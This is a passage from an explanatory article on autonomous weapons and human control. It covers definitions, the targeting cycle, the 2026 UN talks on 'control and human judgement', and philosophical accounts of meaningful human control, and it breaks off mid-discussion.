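# Human control of autonomous weapons, and whether human agency survives when people leave the targeting loop

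## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does it mean for a human to be in the loop?

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. Warships have carried such weapons since about 1980, in the form of guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. Several armed forces own munitions that circle over an area until they detect an enemy radar and then dive into it. Newer designs use software that recognises vehicles or people in camera images. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban, which the United States does not support. Much of the dispute is about what people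 still have to do, and when, for an attack to count as a human decision.

### Definitions

Most writers begin with the US Department of Defense's definition. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy document that officials cite as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one which, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying it for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. The definition depends only on what the weapon does, not on whether it contains AI, learns from experience or flies. A weapon's sophistication therefore doesn't determine whether it qualifies, and even a purely mechanical device can. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy organisation critical of the policy, pointed out that the department had since dropped "human", though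 the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

The directive also defines semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected. The operator may select a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, and leave the missile to home in on a member of it, but naming a type of target is not enough. The same missile can therefore fall into either category. It is semi-autonomous if sent after twelve tanks that a drone crew has just watched cross a bridge, and autonomous if sent to look for any tank of that model in the next valley.

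Other governments have not simply adopted this wording, and in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service still found no agreed definition in use in international forums. Part of the difficulty is technical, because researchers generally treat autonomy as a spectrum of capabilities (*Meaningful Human Command*, 2026), with no obvious place to draw a line. The larger part is political, because the line determines which weapons a future rule would cover. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) describes the political effects of both broad and narrow definitions. The broad definition, which the United States shares with the International Committee of the Red Cross and many campaigners, covers missile interceptors, radar-hunting missiles and even landmines, although the Pentagon's own directive exempts mines. A state that accepted a ban in those terms could lose weapons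 it has relied on for decades. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence chose a narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It could then declare that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Later British doctrine softened the wording.

Lundgren and Wood object to definitions that settle an argument in advance. For example, if a weapon counts as autonomous only when it keeps learning in the field, almost nobody could test one properly before using it, and opponents of autonomous weapons would win by definition. They propose a broad base definition to which lawyers, engineers or diplomats add terms as they need them.

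The disagreement has narrowed somewhat. Lundgren and Wood report that the Geneva expert group settled in 2026 on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons. It covers systems that need no operator to step in while they identify a target, select it and attack it with deadly results. This is close to the American text. They consider it too broad as well, because debris from an intercepted missile can kill someone on the ground, which would make a defensive interceptor a lethal autonomous weapon. Drafters could require that the weapon be meant to kill, but then it would be unclear whether a weapon meant to destroy tanks qualifies, since tanks have crews.

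### One strike, step by step

Armed forces divide an attack into steps called the targeting cycle, or kill chain. American doctrine commonly lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A small drone unit might, for example, attack a howitzer hidden in a line of trees near a farmhouse. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, describes who takes part in a typical strike of this sort in Ukraine. Using one small drone to hit one target occupies three to six people. A pilot flies the drone, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to attack.

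- **Find.** A reconnaissance drone films the trees. A soldier watching the video notices a long straight shape, or image-recognition software marks it.
- **Fix.** The unit works out where the object is and what it is: a howitzer, a decoy or a piece of farm machinery. Software can calculate the position and offer a label, and a person can compare the label with other footage.
- **Track.** Someone or something keeps the object in view. Machines have done this well for a long time.
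- **Target.** The commander chooses the howitzer for attack, considers the farmhouse, picks a weapon and gives the order. Software can suggest which drone to send, and could in principle make the whole choice.
- **Engage.** The pilot steers the drone into the howitzer through its camera. If jamming cuts the video link near the end, software on board can hold the image of the howitzer and finish the approach.
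- **Assess.** A second drone films the result, and a person or a program judges whether the gun still works. If it does, the cycle starts again.

The US Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous even if it acquires, tracks and identifies potential targets, brings them to an operator's attention, ranks the selected ones, times the shot and guides itself to the target at the end, provided that the operator keeps control over the selection. If the unit instead sends the drone towards the trees with software set to strike any howitzer it recognises, the flight and the explosion might look exactly the same from the ground. But the weapon is now autonomous, because nobody has selected the particular howitzer it strikes.

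How far armed forces have already gone in using autonomous weapons depends on what counts as autonomous. The CSIS analysts write that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning a drone that plans its route, navigates without GPS, finds its target and chooses how to strike. Later in the same paper, they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. Both statements can be true only if the first sets a higher standard than the second. The directive's standard is lower than the first because a weapon that follows a route planned by a person still qualifies if it selects its own target at the end.

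Decision-support systems find, rank or recommend targets but leave the formal decision to a person. The best-known example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. These systems are not autonomous weapons, because a human still has to approve the attack. However, the difference can be as small as a setting. If engineers remove the approval step and connect the output to a drone, the same program selects and engages targets.

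Bondar and Mande argue for this reason that the directive should cover both weapons and the software that commands them. This follows from the functional definition, at least for software that acts without approval. Their proposal to include any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill" goes further, since it would seem to cover software that only makes recommendations. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers an update to starting over. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

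Neither proposal settles who selects the target when software suggests it and a person approves it. Formally, the person does. Whether their approval is more than a formality depends on what they know, how long they have to decide and whether they could realistically refuse.

### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is most commonly described by its relation to a "loop". With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. The American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted drone, works this way. Its pilot and sensor operator sit in a ground station, watch the video and release the weapon themselves. With a human *on the loop*, the machine can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on many warships, works this way when its crew sets it to automatic mode, and it then detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles. With humans *out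 of the loop*, nobody acts after the weapon is activated. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, meaning that it circles in the air while it searches. Its crew launches it towards an area, and it attacks a radar there when it detects the right kind of signal, without human confirmation.

The Phalanx is hard to classify with these labels. It is formally on the loop, since its crew can intervene, but a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in little more than three seconds, so a sailor has very little time to notice a mistake and stop the gun. The reference entry *Warfare* (2026) lists the Phalanx with out-of-the-loop systems because a human's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". Whether a crew could intervene usefully depends on their training and the seconds available, which the label does not take into account. The entry also raises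 the case of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its area. Its commander can switch it off, but it is doubtful whether an off switch alone amounts to supervision.

Writers also use "in the loop" differently. The Congressional Research Service applies it to the directive's semi-autonomous weapons, which include "fire and forget" missiles that home in on a chosen target after launch. A human can therefore be in the loop even if no one can intervene during the missile's final approach. *Warfare* classes semi-autonomous weapons as on the loop. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so American policy does not require a human in the loop, though news reports sometimes suggest it does.

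The term "loop" comes from control engineering. An autopilot that holds an aircraft at a fixed height measures the height, compares it with the set value, moves the control surfaces and measures again. Engineers call this closed path of signals a control loop. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) identifies what may be one of the earliest loops to include a person, in a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and co-workers, who studied machines that people operate from a distance. In the diagram, a sensor and an actuator (the part that moves something) already form a loop. A longer circuit carries information to a person, who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine, and carries instructions back. Researchers on aircraft, vehicles and military systems later added "on the loop" for someone who can intervene but does not have to.

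Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase has since lost its original meaning. Someone who asks to be "kept in the loop" at work wants information and usually doesn't expect to act on it, whereas the person in Sheridan's diagram gives commands. They add that most AI decision systems have no loop at all, because data come from many places and the results don't return to those sources. Saying that such a system has a human in the loop therefore reassures people without telling them what the human does. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", after greenwashing, and want people to ask who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any effect.

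Their paper is about AI decision systems in general, and its criticism applies more to some weapons than to others. A pilot steering a drone by its camera is in a control loop in Sheridan's sense. The Phalanx forms such a loop without a human, because its radar tracks both the missile and its own shells and corrects the aim. The criticism is strongest for an officer who approves a list of recommended targets, because calling that officer "in the loop" leaves open all the questions that Wilson and colleagues want answered.

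### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including attacks with any kind of weapon. Three of its rules come up often in this debate.

*Distinction* means that an attacker may target fighters and military objects but not civilians or civilian property. The howitzer in the trees is a lawful target, but the farmhouse is one only if enemy forces are using it.

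*Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Someone therefore has to use the information available before the attack to compare things that have no common unit, such as the destruction of one gun and the probable death of a family.

*Precautions* are the steps that people who plan or decide on an attack must take to spare civilians. These include doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing a weapon and timing that keep harm down, and calling off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive.

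These duties fall on people and the states they serve. The Department of Defense likewise requires people who authorise, direct or operate an autonomous weapon to comply with the law of war. They can hardly do so without some understanding of what the weapon will attack and in what surroundings, even if software selects the targets.

### Acting, controlling and answering

Philosophers in this debate use "agency" to mean the capacity to act for reasons one understands, so that one's own judgement explains the outcome and the outcome can be attributed to it. A person can exercise agency without firing the weapon. The commander who has studied the footage, thought about the farmhouse and ordered the strike exercises agency even though the pilot flies the drone. An officer might instead approve forty recommended targets in a row without opening the files. None of the attacks would happen without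 the officer's approval, but the officer's judgement explains almost nothing about why these places were hit and others were not.

Arguments about autonomous weapons often confuse the questions of who acts, who has control and who is responsible for the result. After launch, the Harpy selects and attacks the target. If anyone has control, it is mainly the people who chose the area, the time and the type of radar signal, and their control is only as good as their knowledge of what else in that area might emit such a signal. If the Harpy destroys a radar at a civilian airport, the officer who ordered the launch, a superior who approved the plan or someone at the manufacturer might be held responsible, and the state may owe reparation whichever of them was at fault. A ship's captain can be held responsible for a collision that happened while the captain slept and another officer steered. Holding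 someone responsible therefore does not show that they, or anyone else, had control at the time.

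## Where did "meaningful human control" come from, and what have governments agreed?

The demand for "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the treaty article that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. Its head, Richard Moyes, coined the phrase in 2013, and the group used it in a paper on Britain's policy towards unmanned weapons. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, notes in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that the paper used the phrase in two ways. In one passage, the group asked the British government to "commit to, and elaborate, meaningful human control over individual attacks", treating control as a goal that still had to be defined. In another, it asked Britain not to develop systems that could attack without such control, so the same undefined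 phrase became a test of which weapons to forbid.

Moyes did give the idea some content. Heather Roff, who worked on it with him from 2014, recalls in CERL's *Magnifying human confusion* that he wanted people to have adequate information about the context, a human operator to take some positive action, and those who plan and carry out an attack to be accountable for it. He applied these requirements to each attack, which in practice meant limiting where and how long a weapon could operate so that someone could foresee its effects. Article 36 added little detail afterwards. According to Roff, Moyes said privately that meaningful human control was a "political concept" for getting governments to a negotiating table.

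The phrase reached the Geneva talks in May 2014 and spread quickly, partly because nobody had defined it precisely. Almost every government agrees that people must have some role in the use of force, so few had reason to oppose "meaningful" control. A state that wanted a ban could take the phrase to mean that a person decides on every target, while a state with automatic guns on its warships could take it to mean the training and supervision its navy already had. If Article 36 had insisted in 2013 that a person fire every shot, states with such guns would probably have lost interest.

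Campaigners then based a treaty proposal on meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) describes a general duty to maintain such control over the use of force. The treaty would also ban weapons that by their nature operate without it and weapons that target people based on data such as weight, heat or sound. Other weapons that select targets would remain legal under specific conditions.

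By 2024, governments had told the UN Secretary-General that they thought control required, among other things, knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings, limits on targets, area and duration, and the ability to interrupt or deactivate the system. Zamani points out that the last requirement does not suit a munition that nobody can call back after launch. It is unclear from the listed requirements whether the standard forbids such a munition or whether other safeguards can make up for the missing off switch.

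Roff complains instead that many people now think "meaningful human control" requires someone to push a button for every shot. She and Moyes meant the rules and procedures by which people govern the use of a weapon. She argues that no one has physical control over a weapon once it is released, and that this was already true of the sling. Roff is a reliable source on what the phrase originally meant, but after a decade of diplomacy its meaning depends at least as much on what governments think they are signing.

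### The American standard

The US standard is slightly older than "meaningful human control". Since 2012 the Department of Defense has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats told the UN that focusing on control would "obscure rather than clarify" the real difficulties, and that a computer might perform some functions better than a person.

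Much of the difference concerns timing. An officer who studies an area, chooses a weapon and launches it has exercised judgement even if nobody can affect the weapon afterwards, whereas "control" suggests that somebody still can. The word "appropriate" also leaves the Pentagon to decide how much judgement a given weapon needs. In a 2016 paper for the Geneva delegates, Roff argued that the two standards amount to the same thing, since both place legal duties on people and let commanders delegate tasks. This is plausible if control means rules and procedures, as she intends. Many governments evidently read "control" differently, because they have spent years arguing over the two words.

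The Pentagon may soon change its standard. President Trump's June memorandum allowed 90 days for updating the directive, and that period ended during the last week of the Geneva expert talks. The department had not published a new version by late September, according to InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Washington Post report.

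### Judgement, control and the order of the words

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 1995 the parties banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war, and many campaigners hoped they would do the same with autonomous weapons. In 2023 the parties instructed a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair circulated a draft, called the "rolling text", and revised it after each round of talks.

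For much of this time the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording was a compromise, since "context-appropriate" reflects the American view that the right amount of human involvement varies, and "control" was the campaigners' term. In January 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair moved the phrase from the duties that international humanitarian law already imposes to the duties specific to autonomous weapons. Supporters could no longer cite its position as evidence that existing law required human judgement and control.

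At the final session, which ended on 4 September 2026, the chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead. "Human" naturally describes both nouns in the old order but only "judgement" in the new one, so a software limit that keeps a drone inside a fixed area could count as control. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate, shows that delegates understood the difference.

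Israel supported the change because the old wording was easy to read as a demand for continuous human control. In its view, people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain also agreed, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that keep an armed force within the law. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one. Greece's reason was that the paragraph still made clear that humans exercise the control. Panama, which also preferred the earlier version, said human control is needed to establish who is legally responsible if an attack turns out to be a war crime.

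Delegates also disagreed about how long control must last. One proposed addition would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the system was operating. Singapore objected that this contradicted the idea of autonomy, and that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, no person could intervene usefully. Bangladesh, by contrast, feared that human involvement would become remote or merely procedural, because the draft allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly".

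The International Committee of the Red Cross took a position between these. It told the group that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. It therefore cared more about the practical measures later in the text, such as limits on target types, area and duration, and insisted that all of them were compulsory. Canada replied that the measures were not existing obligations and did not all have to be applied together.

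The final report kept the phrase "control and human judgement". States that wanted freedom to launch weapons and leave them unsupervised gained a text that does not tie control to a person watching, but they had to accept the word "control", which the United States had long resisted. Campaigners kept that word but lost clear wording that the control must be human. The phrase's legal weight is also disputed. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

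Other safeguards disappeared altogether. Citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, the Washington Post reported that American and Russian negotiators made numerous changes over about 15 hours in a closed session. According to InternetUA's summary, they removed requirements that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably", a reference to ethical considerations, and a provision for people to check AI-identified military targets before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations could not keep up. The changes show only that the American and Russian governments would not accept a written requirement to check targets, not that their forces skip such checks.

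The experts did agree on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which opens by referring to "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". An earlier draft used the phrase "functionally integrated" to describe the components. Legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that the new wording is looser. A missile launcher is clearly part of a missile system, but in a network of sensors and software, the part that finds the target may change from one attack to the next. States might then not know in advance which equipment counts as the weapon or which parts need a legal review. The chair maintained that the meaning had not changed and that the new wording avoided terms delegations might interpret differently.

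Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report failed to reflect all the progress made but gave states a sufficient basis for starting treaty negotiations in November.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting those negotiations. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in August the two organisations jointly warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the convention's review conference start negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to be finished by 2028.

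In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, but that figure includes governments merely "open to" a binding instrument, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

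The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons and raised procedural objections, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Israel also opposed binding rules on a short timetable, Reuters reported in *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

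Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the last night. Løvold favours a treaty, but news agencies confirm the outline of the account. On Friday afternoon the delegates were discussing a "framework protocol". This became a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.

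The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which the expert group will draft in 2027 and 2028. This is some progress, because the 2023 mandate covered only elements of an instrument. But governments still haven't decided whether the instrument will be binding, and will do so only at the end of the process. No government has promised to accept any prohibition.

The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the agreement a significant achievement. He told AFP, in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), that the next stage should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which it allows subject to regulation. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also welcomed the result but acknowledged in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that Guterres had hoped for more. A diplomat from a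 country that favours new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The Red Cross said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control", a phrase diplomats had by then dropped.

Under the consensus rule, any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. A majority that prefers a weak agreement to none therefore has reason to keep lowering its demands, while a reluctant state can keep refusing. The rule also encourages wording that each side can interpret in its own way, such as "control and human judgement".

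Still, one argument for the rule is that it keeps the main producers of these weapons in the talks. States that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions concluded treaties outside the convention in 1997 and 2008, and neither the United States nor Russia has joined them. Some observers now recommend doing the same for autonomous weapons. This could produce clear rules much sooner, but at first they would probably bind few of the countries most likely to build such weapons. Human Rights Watch argues that a ban stigmatises a weapon and so influences even governments that reject the treaty.

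### Two disputes in the United States

In early 2026 the Department of Defense quarrelled with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over how the military could use the model. The department wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, for which it considered current models too unreliable. Defence officials said they planned neither, but would not let a supplier decide which lawful operations they could carry out. At the end of February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged this in court. Its terms were stricter than government policy, since the directive permits autonomous weapons that pass the required reviews. But the terms allowed decision support, and American forces used Claude on the first day of the war with Iran, according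 to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy pilot, proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that is meant to require "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. It would write the Pentagon's 2023 directive into law, so that the Pentagon could not drop the requirement of human judgement by revising its own rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee adopted the amendment in June 2026 and sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against the bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. The amendment had not become law by 3 December, when Congress was still considering additions to the bill (*Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, The Washington Sun, December 2026). Even if enacted, a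 statute that only repeats the directive would not require a person to approve each attack.

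## What would make human control meaningful?

The Geneva delegates dropped the phrase "meaningful human control" without settling what such control consists of. By then, lawyers, philosophers and policy analysts had worked on that question for about a decade. Most start from two premises that Article 36 put to the delegates in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016). The first is that machines should not apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantial sense. A hypothetical case shows how much opinions differ on what else is needed.

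### A munition sent after radars

Suppose a commander wants to destroy the radars that guide an enemy's anti-aircraft missiles. Intelligence reports place two of them, mounted on trucks, somewhere in 20 square kilometres of farmland that includes a village with a small hospital. The commander has a loitering munition similar to the Harpy. It compares the radio signals it receives with a stored library of enemy radar signals, and when one matches, it dives at the source and explodes. If it finds no match within an hour, it disarms itself and crashes. It has no radio link, so nobody can see what it has found or call it back after launch.

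The two radars are lawful targets where they stand. But a truck could reach the hospital within ten minutes, and someone in the area might switch on a weather radar whose signal resembles one in the library.

### A fresh judgement for every attack

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) lists four elements of control, and Article 36 gave the same list in its own paper for the same meeting. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, meaning that it responds in expected ways, seldom fails, does little harm when it fails, and ordinary users can understand how it works. Users need accurate information about the outcome they want, the weapon, and the place where it will operate. Someone has to judge and act while that information is still current, with some possibility of intervening later. Finally, people must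 answer for the result, including those who built the weapon or supplied the intelligence if they were at fault.

The case for these requirements is mainly legal. Because the duties of humanitarian law fall on people, Article 36 argues that people must judge each attack separately. A machine that strikes heat patterns typical of armoured vehicles carries out a process without applying the law, so a commander has to anticipate the results and decide whether they would be legal.

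The group's main fear is that autonomy will stretch the meaning of "attack". If a single launch order covered a whole province for a week, a commander could approve it based on its expected overall results, even if many of the strikes would be illegal on their own. Roff and Moyes therefore insist on control at the tactical level. A general's approval of a campaign cannot replace human judgement about each attack, and a machine may not move from one attack to the next without a new human decision.

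An attack can still include several targets, such as the vehicles of one column, and the law doesn't say how far apart they may be. Article 36's rule of thumb is that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer time mean less control, because people and objects come and go and the commander's aims may change. But a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land.

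The radar commander knows her weapon better than she knows the area. Her intelligence concerns two particular trucks, so she can say she is making one attack on a specific objective. If she had launched the munition at whatever radars might turn up, it would in effect have set its own objective, which Article 36 rules out. Letting it search over inhabited farmland for an hour is harder to defend. Article 36 says a system that operates for longer may need some means of timely intervention, but doesn't specify how long. Roff and Moyes add that the intervention could come from another system or process as well as from a person, so a timer that ended the search after ten minutes might help. The commander can use the four elements to work out how to gain more control, but not whether she already has enough. Roff and Moyes acknowledge this and regard the threshold as a political choice.

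### Enough knowledge to judge an attack lawful

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Washington think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) began with weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. They concluded that people have meaningful control if three conditions are met. First, they make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that their action is lawful. Third, designers have tested the weapon and operators have trained with it, so that the operators can control it effectively.

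They had three worries. The first was that nobody might be accountable after a malfunction. The second was that people might lose moral responsibility for decisions that call for moral judgement, such as weighing civilian deaths against a military gain. The third was safety, since a weapon that is legal when it works could attack many wrong targets if it failed.

Much of their argument rests on the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see. All of the pilot's information comes from sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile. The pilot still has control, because the pilot combines that information with knowledge of the weapon and the general situation to decide whether to fire. Someone who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on lacks that control, even if each press fires a weapon. A definition that treated the pilot and the button-presser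 alike would be little help in understanding what autonomy changes.

Horowitz and Scharre used this argument against the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons. In 2014 the committee had demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Hardly anyone in the history of war has had that awareness, and even a catapult shot could not be aborted after release. Horowitz and Scharre ask only for adequate information, which several people may share. The planner who chose a target and the pilot who releases the bomb are each responsible for their own part.

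Under these conditions, the radar commander probably has control. She decides consciously, knows which signals trigger the munition, has reason to believe the radars are there, and relies on a tested weapon and a trained crew. The missing radio link doesn't rule out control, since in Horowitz and Scharre's view people can control a weapon they cannot recall if they understand its behavior and limits. She would not meet the conditions if she had never asked whether anyone nearby used a weather radar.

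But the precedents don't quite fit her case. A catapult stone lands within seconds, and the pilot chooses the aircraft the missile flies at. The commander's information has to remain true for an hour, and she can't know which emitter the munition will find. The older weapons show that people can control a weapon they can't recall, but not that this control lasts through an hour's search.

### Tracking and tracing

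In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers of technology Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what control people need to be morally responsible for what a machine does. They base their answer on a theory of responsibility for ordinary actions.

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published that theory in 1998. They hold that a person can be responsible for an action even if some of its causes were beyond the person's control, provided that the person has "guidance control" over it. This requires, first, that the process leading to the action responds to reasons, so that a person with a strong reason to act differently would often enough recognise it and act on it. An agoraphobic who sees someone in the street who needs help but cannot leave the house fails this condition. Second, the process must be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing.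 Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this condition because they chose to rely on the coin, so they can't blame it for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its crew and their procedures as one extended process of decision. The first part of guidance control then becomes *tracking*: the system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices lie between a person and the final effect. To make this more exact they use Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, according to which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose that a commander uses some method, perhaps a camera with recognition software, to find out whether children are present at a target. The method tracks the fact if both of these statements hold:

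- If children were present, the method would report them.
- If no children were present, the method would not report any.

The statements are about what would happen across a range of situations, so a good record is not enough. One image classifier was very good at telling wolves from huskies, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon must also act on what it detects. If the presence of children gives the commander a reason to hold fire, the weapon must hold fire when it detects them.

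The second part of guidance control becomes *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand its capabilities and possible effects, and must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The word comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver too drunk to react is still responsible for a crash, because responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink and drive.

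The same person has to understand the weapon's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overrate the weapon. The weapon is then outside meaningful human control, even though nobody has bad intentions.

The radar munition does badly on tracking because, like the classifier that relied on snow, it responds to something that usually accompanies the right target. If an enemy crew parked beside the hospital, the commander would have a strong reason not to strike, but the munition would still dive. It would also dive at a weather radar with a matching signal. The same munition might satisfy tracking if it were used over open sea or empty desert, where these situations would hardly ever occur. Santoni de Sio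 and van den Hoven allow for this in discussing self-driving cars, where they say that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could still be under control if it had a lane to itself. Whether the munition satisfies tracing depends on the commander's training.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They conclude that she controls the weapon, because it serves her purposes, and that she is plainly guilty. Oddly, the same reasoning implies that a commander who did not care about the hospital would have more control over the radar munition than one who did, even if the munition, the area and the hour were identical. They can accept this because they think control makes people responsible for their actions without making those actions good. But the reasoning also means that an engineer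 cannot establish whether a weapon satisfies tracking without first settling whose reasons it ought to follow.

Reasons may also fail to settle a choice even when none has been overlooked. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they aren't exactly equal either, since a small rise in lawyers' pay wouldn't settle the choice. Commanders can face similar choices when judging proportionality, because military advantage and civilian lives have no common unit. If the munition detected both trucks, and the more valuable one stood nearer to some houses, its software would need a rule for choosing between them, and that rule might not express any reason the commander had. Kozlovski finds no adequate answer to this problem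 in existing proposals for tracking.

### Levels of supervision

The accounts so far apply one standard to every weapon, but the amount of supervision needed may depend on the weapon. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey 2018) distinguishes five levels of supervision. Noel Sharkey, who chairs the committee that Horowitz and Scharre criticised, judges these levels by how they affect human thinking. Psychologists distinguish slow deliberation from fast, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. Someone thinking automatically may take a man firing a rifle for a fighter because they don't look around and notice the wolf that is after his goats. Sharkey fears that operators will think this way when software presents them with a single target to approve. He expects worse if they have only a short time to veto the target. The attack then goes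 ahead unless somebody objects, which undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) adopt these levels with small changes but argue that no single level could suit all weapons.

| Level | What people and software do | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person considers a target and starts the attack | Ideal | Normal requirement |
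| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable with enough time to deliberate | Normal requirement |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable | Possible for targets planned in advance, or where there are no civilians |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person can veto it | Unacceptable | Possible only for defence against objects such as incoming missiles |
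| 5 | Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Unacceptable | Ruled out, unless area and time are extremely limited |

Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, base their requirements on three roles they think people must keep. One is the *fail-safe actor*, who prevents a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. Machines make different mistakes from people. In tests, image-recognition systems have taken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. So even if a weapon made fewer errors than soldiers on average, a person might still catch some of its errors.

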